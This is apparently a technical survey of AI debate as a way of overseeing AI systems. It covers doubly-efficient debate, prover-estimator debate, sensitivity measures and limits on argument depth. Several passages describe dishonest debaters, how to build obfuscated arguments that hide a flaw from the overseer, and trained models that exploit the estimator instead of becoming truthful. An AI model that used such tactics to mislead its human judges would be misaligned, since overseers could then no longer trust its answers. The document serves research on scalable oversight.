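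Since DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3, a proof that some function needs many queries would also prove that it needs a large circuit. If a function in NP needed at least log n + 6 queries, its circuits would need at least 8n gates.

When *Debate is efficient with your time* appeared in February 2026, this would have been a record lower bound on circuit size for a specific function. According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the best such bounds then known were about 5n gates for circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and 3.1n for circuits that may use any two-input gate. In April, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) still listed finding a specific function in NP whose circuits must grow faster than linearly as an open problem.

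In November, an OpenAI model solved that problem in a preprint about matrix multiplication. The function is element distinctness, which determines whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the result only after OpenAI published the preprint. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the computer-checked proof and added the step from the preprint's networks to ordinary circuits.

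A lower bound of log n + 6 queries would therefore no longer give a record lower bound on circuit size, but a bound of 2 log n would be a major result, because it would imply at least n²/8 gates. The new result doesn't determine how many queries element distinctness needs, since a function that requires large circuits may still have a debate in which the judge makes few queries.

The method can't prove P ≠ NP by showing that a problem in NP needs circuits larger than every polynomial. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, so the judge needs at most c × log n queries to decide it, for some constant c. The method can then prove a lower bound of at most nᶜ/8 gates, which is polynomial.

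### Debates with random spot checks

Theorists in the 1990s had already studied debates in which the judge reads only a small part. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined two political candidates and a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few bits of their debate. They proved that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can judge a debate on any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the question.

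This doesn't contradict the minimum of log n − 3 queries, because the two theories count differently:

| | Debate query complexity | Probabilistically checkable debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Counts as queries | Free |
| How the judge chooses positions | From the bits read so far | From the question and O(log n) coin tosses |
| Errors under optimal play | None | A limited chance of accepting a false "yes" |
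| Bits the judge reads | O(log n) | A constant number |
| Class | PSPACE/poly | PSPACE |

In both cases, the judge must be able to reach any part of a long transcript. Condon and colleagues note that a judge who reads a constant number of bits without tossing coins can solve only problems in P. Such a judge always looks in the same few places for a given question, so the rest of the debate has no effect. In the 2026 method, Bob's choice of a gate replaces the coins.

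The 1990s proof starts from the game in which Alice and Bob set the variables of a formula. In every round, the debaters repeat the earlier moves and answer new challenges. A debater who is about to lose may try to stall by changing the record. The judge reads each debater's last round. If they agree on every variable's value, the judge checks the formula. If they don't, the judge picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random, reads it and Bob's round just before it, and compares both with the final records. A debater who stalls for long must break the rules or contradict their own final record in many rounds. With 100 variables and 4,000 rounds, the judge accepts a false formula at most 5% of the time, and never rejects a true one if Alice plays well.

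So far the judge reads four whole rounds. To reduce this to a few bits, the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. Alice then adds a proof that the judge would have ruled for her. By the PCP theorem, she can write this proof so that checking a few random bits exposes a false one with a fixed probability. Repeating the check makes errors less likely.

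In a variant, the judge never names the wrong winner but may answer "I don't know" up to half the time. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues also studied debates in which one debater makes only random moves, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*. Here too, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate.

Repeating every earlier move makes the debate much longer. Drucker replaced the repetition with codes designed for two-way conversations over unreliable lines. If the ordinary judge's circuit has s gates, the new debate is about s long, up to logarithmic factors.

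Unlike the theorem about ordinary debate, the constant-bits theorem does not relativise. Russell and Sundaram proved that for an oracle chosen at random, a judge who reads only O(nᵏ) bits of the debate, for any fixed k, cannot decide all of PSPACE. For example, if the judge reads O(n³) bits, a question may depend on whether the oracle answers "yes" to some string of n⁶ bits. Alice can write down such a string, but the judge can't read enough of it to query the oracle with it.

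### Costs outside the query count

The same difficulty arises when the oracle represents human judgment. In the 2026 method, the judge ends by checking a single logic gate, which requires no human judgment. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how asking a human questions would change the number of queries.

We can get one upper bound by treating each question to the human as a gate with many inputs. Alice lists the person's answers along with the other values, and Bob may dispute one of them. Suppose the computation has a billion steps and the disputed question is whether a contract passage of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, is fair. The judge reads 30 bits to locate the dispute, 10,000 bits of text and one bit for Alice's answer, then asks the person once. Nearly all of what the judge reads is the passage. The query count doesn't depend on how long the person takes to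 decide or whether they answer correctly.

The count also leaves out what the judge must know beforehand. To check gate number 703,112, the judge must know its type and which two gates feed into it. A simple rule may supply this information for a regular circuit, but a judge who relies on advice may need a table of polynomial length, and someone must check that the table is correct.

The transcript can be exponentially longer than the part the judge reads. In the example with 33 queries, Alice writes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, after the ordinary debate ends, and Bob has to find any mistake in them. Playing the ordinary debate well may still take exponential time. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether O(log n) queries are enough when the debaters have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already shown that a constant number of human judgments is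 sometimes enough for such debaters.

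## Debate between agents with limited computation

Refuting a false claim can take far more computation than making it. Suppose Alice claims that a formula with 100 variables is true when it is false, and sets the first variable at random. Bob can still force a win, but to be sure of choosing the right value for the second variable, he may have to go through 2⁹⁹ combinations of the remaining values. At a billion per second, this would take about 20 trillion years. If he guesses instead, he may turn a winning position into a losing one long before few enough variables are left to search. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE assumes that Bob can finish the search, so it doesn't apply here.

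### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023 to close this gap. A protocol consists of rules for the judge and an honest strategy for each debater. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The protocol solves a problem if it meets two conditions, for some constants c above one half and s below it:

- When the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
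- When the right answer is "no", Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, whatever she does.

The honest strategies must run in polynomial time, but the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. The judge's running time may grow at most linearly with the length of the question and of one query to the human-judgment oracle (a "judge query" in this section). The number of judge queries should ideally stay constant however long the computation is.

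The debaters can consult the oracle too, but the definition doesn't count their queries, because these stand for an AI model's predictions of what people would say. During training, the model debates against itself, and real people answer only the judge's queries. After training, the debates continue without people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

These debates can't solve any problem that a polynomial-time computer with the same oracle couldn't, since such a computer could play the two honest strategies against each other and see which wins. They do save human effort, because a computation that requires a million human judgments may need only one in a debate.

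### Halving the computation

The first protocol is the halving game for long computations, with a polynomial limit on the number of steps. A *configuration* is everything a machine needs in order to continue from a given point, namely its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. Alice claims that the machine gets from a starting configuration to a final one in T steps. The debate then goes as follows:

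1. Alice states the configuration halfway through the disputed steps.
2. Bob disputes either the first half or the second.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob disputed, until one step is left.
4. The judge carries out that step and asks a person if it calls for human judgment.

The published pseudocode mistakenly continues with the half that Bob did not dispute, but the proof uses the disputed half, as here.

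For example, suppose a program reads the eight clauses of a contract in order, asks a person whether each is fair, and counts the unfair ones. A configuration is the number of clauses read and the count so far. Clauses 3, 5 and 8 are unfair, but Alice claims that the final count is two.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's count before and after | Her count at the midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
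| 1 to 8 | 0 and 2 | 0 after step 4 | First |
| 1 to 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 after step 2 | Second |
| 3 to 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 after step 3 | First |

Only step 3 is left. Alice's count stays at 0 in this step, so she is claiming clause 3 is fair. The judge asks a person, who says it is unfair. Bob wins after one human judgment instead of eight.

Alice could have admitted that the count after step 4 was 1. Her final count would then have implied only one unfair clause in the second half, which contains two, so Bob would have disputed that half. As in the debate about primes, whenever the result is false, at least one half is false and Bob can dispute it.

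Bob chooses by running the first half himself. If his midpoint differs from Alice's, he disputes the first half, and otherwise he disputes the second. In the example this takes him four steps, then two, then one. With T steps in dispute, he needs fewer than T in total. Alice has to run the program only once.

If the program uses S cells of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds:

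- The honest debaters need O(T log T) time. The factor log T comes from keeping track of the head's position.
- The judge needs O(S log T) time, to read about log T configurations of S cells each.
- The judge asks for a constant number of human judgments.

With a million steps and 1,000 cells, for example, the judge reads about 20 configurations (20,000 cells) and asks a person at most once.

The debate follows one path through a binary delegation tree, in which each node is a claim that a stretch of the computation is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the depth of this tree as log T for a computation of T steps. Each extra level doubles the honest debaters' work but gives the judge only one more configuration to read. If the debaters can carry out a trillion steps, the tree can have about 40 levels. The debaters'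 time therefore limits the depth long before the judge's time does.

### Checking one entry in a full transcript

The halving protocol works badly for programs that use a lot of memory, because the judge has to read whole configurations. The second protocol avoids this with cross-examination. Alice writes out a transcript with one entry for each step of the program, much as she writes out the value of every gate in the debate about a circuit. Bob runs the program himself and names a wrong entry, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if necessary.

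The debaters again need O(T log T) time and the judge asks for a constant number of human judgments, but the judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of one question to a person. The judge's time no longer depends on the memory S, so the protocol works for every polynomial-time computation.

Suppose a contract review takes a billion steps, uses ten million bits of memory and asks people about passages of 10,000 bits. In the halving protocol, the judge reads 30 configurations, or 300 million bits. With a full transcript, the judge reads 10,000 bits and a 30-bit position for each, or about 310,000 bits in total.

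If the disputed step requires no human judgment, the judge reads only about log T bits. This answers the question that *Debate is efficient with your time* left open about debaters with limited computing power, but only for problems in P, not for the rest of PSPACE.

Cryptographers had already used a similar method to check computations run on rented computers. Ran Canetti and colleagues considered a client who gives the same program to several providers and knows only that at least one is honest. If two providers return different results, a referee finds the step where their computations diverge and repeats only that step to identify a provider that is wrong. *Verde* (2025) applies this method to machine-learning programs, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of the earlier protocols is in commercial use, where it gives competing providers a reason to be truthful. These referees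 can repeat the disputed step themselves, but a debate about a contract may end with a question that only a person can answer.

Both debate protocols assume that the debaters have a program to follow. If Alice has to find a solution, she first writes it down as a *witness*, and the debate is about the program that checks it. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves students' learning, without saying how to find out. The witness would be a research plan with a justification for each step, and the program would check the justifications and carry out the plan.

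Debate extends to problems in NP when the debaters have a witness, including problems whose solutions take many human judgments to check. But the time limit on the honest debaters doesn't include finding the witness, which may take much longer. If Alice overlooks the only bus timetable that works, she loses the debate even though the right answer is "yes".

### When people disagree

People disagree about whether a clause is fair, so a more realistic debate uses the random version of the oracle, where each query is like asking a randomly chosen person.

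Chance causes two problems for a debate. Alice could pick convenient outcomes, as we saw with the halving game. She could also misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over T steps these errors could add up to a wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve the first problem by having the debaters choose the outcomes together. For each step of the computation, they do the following:

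1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
4. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to challenge Alice's probability.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 that the next bit is 1, and the debaters pick the numbers 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and they keep only the fractional part, 0.3. Because 0.3 is less than 0.75, the next bit is 1. As long as one debater picks at random, every fractional part is equally likely, and the other debater can't influence it. The protocol requests each number from a separate copy so that a debater can't adjust to the opponent's number.

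If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit determines the outcome without any human judgment. If he stops it, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the proportion who say "yes" with Alice's probability. In the caffeine example, Alice might exclude a study and predict that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. She wins the challenge if the proportion is close enough to 75%.

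The second problem requires a condition on the program. Let p be the probability that it answers "yes" with oracle O, and p′ the probability with another oracle O′. Let δ be the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying "yes" to any query. The program is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every question and every O′,

|p − p′| < K × δ

K therefore limits how much small errors in the oracle's probabilities can change the final answer. Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports that person's answer. If each person's probability of saying "yes" changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, the program's probability also changes by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. If the program reports whether an odd number of the 1,000 people say "yes", K is about 1,000. When each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, this program gives the wrong result 43% of the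 time. For a program with T steps, K is at most proportional to T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that an answer this sensitive to small errors means little. But their own example, a contract in which every passage must be correct, can be just as sensitive. If a program asks one person about each of 1,000 clauses and approves the contract only if every answer is "fair", K is about 1,000.

Asking more people about each clause can lower K. If everyone would agree about every clause, taking the majority answer of 21 people lowers K to about 4. This helps less when people are evenly divided on a clause, because a small change in opinion can then reverse the majority.

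### Why the number of judgments grows as K²

A dishonest Alice can misstate every probability slightly, but together these errors change the answer by less than K times the largest error. To keep this change below 1/150, the judge must be able to detect errors of about 1/(150K). Measuring a proportion ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many people, so the number of human judgments grows as K².

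In the published protocol, the judge asks 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 people. Even when K is 1, this is about 20 million people for one challenge. The number stays constant as the computation gets longer, but no one could collect that many judgments for each training example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make the proof work, so a more careful analysis might reduce them.

Running the program directly takes at most T human judgments. If we ignore constant factors, the debate saves judgments only if K² is smaller than T. For a program with a million steps, K must therefore be well below 1,000. With the published constants, even a program with a K of 1 must require more than 20 million judgments before the debate saves any.

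The honest debaters also need more time, O(K² T log T), because they estimate the probability at every step by sampling their own predictions of human judgment. With a million steps and K = 1, this takes about 80 trillion samples.

The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 if the program gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this minimum to about 98%, but may require 101 times as many human judgments.

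Sampling more people corrects for random variation, but not for mistakes that most people share. If 75% of people wrongly see a flaw in a study, Alice wins the challenge by predicting 75%. UK AISI therefore requires robustness to systematic errors as well as enough samples to correct for random variation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof shows that the honest debater wins often enough, but it measures time only by the number of oracle queries. It also uses different constants from the paper and takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not cover how Alice and Bob choose them together.

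### The need for a complete argument

All these protocols require an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. In the halving protocol, nobody writes down the whole argument, but the honest debaters still have to work through every step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the extra work with an AI programmer that writes a large change to a piece of software. In a debate that breaks the question down as it goes, a reviewer might claim that one function returns the wrong value, and the dispute might narrow to which version of a library is installed. The programmer explains only the parts the reviewer attacks. In doubly-efficient debate, the programmer must first document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

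For some problems, every argument of this kind may be exponentially long. To show directly that a formula is true when Bob sets 50 of its variables, Alice has to reply to each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of his choices. Doubly-efficient debate can't solve every problem in PSPACE unless some shorter kind of argument always exists, which most researchers think is unlikely.

Even for a problem in P, the argument for an answer may be too long to produce. An AI model might solve the problem quickly with methods it learned in training, but spelling out the reasoning in steps that people can judge would take far more time than the model has.

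The honest debaters must also predict human judgment accurately on every question that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be too strong, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI models with equal abilities and proper incentives, at least one of which is truthful. The point about equal abilities applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The point about truthfulness still applies, because the theorems prove that an honest strategy can win but not that training will find it. If Bob never learns to object, Alice's false answers are accepted.

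Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask whether an honest debater could win in polynomial time without a complete argument that people can check. The obvious approach is to let debaters make claims they have not fully worked out, and to examine only the disputed ones. But this lets a dishonest debater use an obfuscated argument, which takes polynomial time to produce but may take exponential time to refute.

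## How hidden flaws limit the depth of recursive arguments

An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument split into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the flawed one. Irving and others had pointed out that optimal play might sometimes take too much computation. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people arguing for wrong answers to physics questions could often create this situation deliberately, and that no known debate rule prevented it.

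### Knowing that a flaw exists

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and finding them would take far longer than either debater has. Alice argues that the number is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
2. No prime from X up to RSA-2048 itself divides it.

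Bob knows that at least one claim is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor, which we have assumed he can't do. After 20 rounds of halving, there are about a million ranges. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so at most two of the ranges contain a factor. If Bob picks a range at random, his chance of exposing the lie is about two in a million.

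Bob can still tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. If Alice argues correctly that RSA-2048 is not prime, she has to show that the quick test is reliable, and the proof has many steps. Bob can claim that one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. The judge can check a few steps, but they will almost certainly all be correct even if Alice is dishonest. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that debate would have no advantage over writing out the whole argument and having a model trained to imitate a human check it.

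Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. An honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence than failing to find a factor. They worry more about arguments that lack such an obvious difference, and they describe how to construct them.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend "A", she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both claims are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. She defends "if A, then F" in the same way. After k levels there are 2ᵏ claims, exactly one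 of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one to someone who can't tell whether A, B and the other statements she picked are true.

Arguments in ordinary language are less tidy, but Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated ones for all the physics questions they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than checking every node, though they did not systematically test whether other experts could find them. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. In one of them, the debaters' probabilities for a final claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

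The same problem affects amplification, because a tree may contain subquestions that the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if following random branches would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore either be small or hold up unless many of its steps are wrong, a kind of robustness that later work defined precisely.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

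In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a long program but can still say that it probably has one and ask for more tests.

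The debate has d levels and follows these rules:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice receives a small starting reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule determines the claim's answer from theirs.
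3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one, Alice wins the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until they reach the bottom level.
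6. A person answers the last subclaim. Alice wins or loses the difference between this answer and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. The stakes are highest at the bottom and shrink by a factor of ρ with each level up. The starting reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Suppose Alice claims that 99 statements are all true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each statement is equally likely to be the only false one, so each has a 98/99 probability of being true. His figures are consistent, so Alice wins nothing in step 4. She then picks a statement and says 98/99 is too low. She wins 1/99 if the statement is true and loses 98/99 if it is false. Since 98 of the 99 statements are true, her average gain is zero.

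### The corrected theorem

The theorem about this protocol depends on how much errors in the parts of an argument affect its conclusion. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the answer built from them has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors in different subanswers are correlated.

The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in this definition that had made the 2025 version's main theorem incorrect. The original definition limited errors in *conditional* probabilities, which take the answers to other subclaims as given, while the new one limits errors in *marginal* probabilities, which consider each subclaim alone. If all 99 statements are true but Bob says that exactly one is false, each marginal probability is off by only 1/99. But given that the first 98 are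 true, Bob's probabilities imply that the last one is certainly false, so that conditional probability is off by 1. Only the marginal probability of the chosen subclaim carries over to the next level, so Alice can win only a small amount from Bob there.

The corrected theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness:* If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect to win at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
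- *Soundness:* For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average winnings to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the proportion of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin of error. This holds even if her splits are unstable or nobody can answer her subclaims.

For soundness, Bob may need a circuit whose size is proportional to q × 2³𐞥 × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Each gate may query Alice's strategy. The exponential term arises because Bob assigns a probability to each of the 2𐞥 combinations of answers. This term is about a billion with ten subclaims and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ with 99, so the protocol is suitable only when a claim is split into a small number of subclaims.

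The margin η also has to be small compared with the reward for honesty, or an agent might do just as well by lying. Since that reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the size of the circuit grows as ρ²ᵈ⁺². When ρ is 4 and d is 6, this factor is about 270 million. So for deep trees, the bound is lower than the computation needed to check all qᵈ leaves only if ρ² is smaller than q.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply. To guarantee 95% correct answers, ε has to be 0.01. With ρ = 4 and d = 6, the theorem then allows Alice to be unable to answer the subclaims for at most about one question in 1.6 million, and the same limit applies to unstable splits.

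The proof shows that a good reply for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. It improves Bob's probabilities step by step by comparing them with the correct answers, which nobody has for hard questions. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a billion-parameter model to play the 2025 version on reading-comprehension questions, and found that the copies exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of becoming truthful. Larger models might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

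### Why correct but delicate arguments lose

Now suppose that all 99 statements are true and Alice knows it. Bob can again claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each statement a 98/99 probability of being true. Alice picks any statement and says that this probability is too low. The judge confirms that the statement is true, and she wins 1/99.

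Bob spreads one large error over 99 subclaims, so each is only slightly off. With ρ = 4 and one level, this lie reduces her winnings to about a sixth of the 1/16 she would have won if he had been honest.

Bob can't do this to a robust argument. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a drug, and 66 of them really do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. So if Bob says the claim is false and wants to be consistent, he must give at least one of the 66 papers a probability that is too low by at least 17/66, or about 0.26. Alice picks that paper and wins at least that much. If Bob gives honest probabilities instead, they contradict his estimate for the main claim, and Alice wins 1/4 in step 4. Both amounts are larger than 1/16, so Bob does better by telling the truth from the start.

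Prover-estimator debate rejects delicate arguments, in which one small error can change the conclusion, because the protocol can't distinguish true ones from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions of human judgment, where such an argument deserves suspicion. But this rule also excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. The researchers suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

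Barnes made the same criticism in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, and did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Solving them requires a way to recognise a true argument that is long and fragile, but the protocol rejects all such arguments. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

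### Fractional block sensitivity

Stability equals a quantity that complexity theorists already used. Suppose a rule f combines q subanswers into one answer. A *sensitive block* is a set of subanswers such that reversing all of them changes the result. If f takes the majority vote of 99 papers, with 66 in favour and 33 against, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, is the solution to a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. We give every sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least zero. For each subanswer, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Then

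ρ = the largest possible value of Σ w(B), summed over all sensitive blocks.

The number ρ is also the smallest total weight we can give the subanswers if each subanswer i has a weight t(i) of at least zero and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. If we find weights of both kinds with the same total, that total must be ρ.

For the 66-to-33 majority, we can give equal weight to every group of 17 among the 66 papers. Each paper is in 17/66 of these groups, so the total weight can reach 66/17 before any paper exceeds its limit. For the second calculation, we give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so its weight is at least 1, and the total weight of the papers is again 66/17. Therefore ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

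| Alice's claim | Smallest change that reverses it | Weight t on each part claimed true | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 99 parts are true | Any one of the 99 | 1 | 99 |
| A majority is true, 66 to 33 | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 | 66/17, about 4 |
| A majority is true, 50 to 49 | Any one of the 50 | 1 | 50 |

ρ depends on the answers as well as the rule. If Alice claims that the 99 parts are not all true and names a false one, ρ is only 1, because reversing her conclusion requires reversing that answer.

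Fractional block sensitivity differs from ordinary block sensitivity, which *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions* (2026) defines as the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. At most three groups of 17 fit in the 66 papers without overlapping, so the ordinary measure is 3. The fractional measure also counts overlapping groups by giving them fractional weights, and the resulting number matches Bob's chance of finding a lie.

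### Checking one random path

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, used this connection to design a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions by claiming that most published papers on the subject support it. The rules set a limit ρ on the sensitivity of her arguments. At each level, the debate goes as follows:

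1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. She loses if her answers don't imply the claim, or if people can't easily verify that her way of splitting it is valid.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her argument. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

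After d levels, a person answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

For the 66-to-33 majority, Bob picks one of the 66 papers that Alice counts in favour, each with equal probability. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so his chance of picking one of those is at least 17/66. He doesn't need to know whether any particular paper is sound.

In the general case, a lie loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever strategy Alice uses. To prove this, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims that she answered incorrectly. Reversing her answers in B would make all her answers right, which would change the result to the correct one. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights t add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob's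 pick is therefore in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and in that case Alice must defend another false answer at the next level. The chance that this happens at all d levels is at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and a person at the bottom then finds that her answer is wrong.

An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims and keep her arguments below the limit never loses. The debaters can therefore repeat the debate many times, and a single loss is enough to reject an answer. With 99 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice loses each debate over a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates expose the answer as false at least 99% of the time. Each debate checks one of the tree's 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

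This improves on prover-estimator debate in three ways. The guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Bob's strategy works against any Alice, whereas his reply in prover-estimator debate depends on her strategy and may be hard to learn. It also works if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that prover-estimator debate needs some guarantee that Bob knows whatever Alice knows.

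Bob has to solve the linear program, which may have almost 2𐞥 constraints, one for each sensitive block. That is too many to list when q is 99. For a simple rule such as a majority, Bob can work out the weights directly instead.

### How many queries any protocol needs

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same tree. A query here is one question to the human-judgment oracle, asked by either Bob or the judge. They assume that Bob is honest and helps the judge, that both of them can see the whole tree, and that they can ask Alice anything. The aim is to determine the right answer at the root with an error probability of at most ε. If every node has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, they need at least

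(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

queries between them.

The first step of the proof is to show that sensitivities multiply from level to level. Suppose a 66-to-33 majority decides the root, and a similar majority decides each of its subclaims. Reversing 17 of the 66 true subclaims reverses the root, and each of those requires reversing 17 of the 66 true leaves below it. That is 289 leaves out of 4,356, so the sensitivity of the whole tree is 4,356/289, or about 15, which is the square of 66/17.

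Suppose Bob and the judge ask m questions in total. We pick a sensitive block of leaves at random, with probabilities proportional to the best weights w for the whole tree. Each leaf is in this block with probability at most 1/ρᵈ, so the chance that any of the m questions concerns the block is at most m/ρᵈ. This bound must therefore hold for at least one specific block.

If human judgment were reversed on exactly those leaves, the right answer at the root would change, but Bob and the judge would notice a difference only if they asked about one of those leaves. Their probability of answering "yes" can therefore change by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right in both cases with error at most ε, they must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − ε in one case and at most ε in the other. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

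### The depth limit

We can turn this bound around to get a limit on effective depth. With m queries, d can't exceed the logarithm of m/(1 − 2ε) to base ρ. If the budget is 10,000 queries and ε is 0.1, ρᵈ can be at most 12,500. The largest possible depths are then:

| Queries by Bob and the judge | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A million | 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
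| A trillion | 40 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

These are upper limits, but the protocol of Li and colleagues comes close to them. It needs about 2.3 × ρᵈ debates, with one query each, to expose a lie 90% of the time. So with 10,000 queries it can handle six levels when ρ is 4, three when ρ is 10 and two when ρ is 50.

The limit has the same form as the one for running a whole tree, with ρ in place of the fan-out. If every agent asks 99 subquestions, a million calls are enough to run three full levels of the tree. If the answers at every node split 66 to 33, the limit for a million queries is ten levels. If all 99 subanswers must be right, ρ equals the fan-out and debate saves almost no computation compared with running the whole tree.

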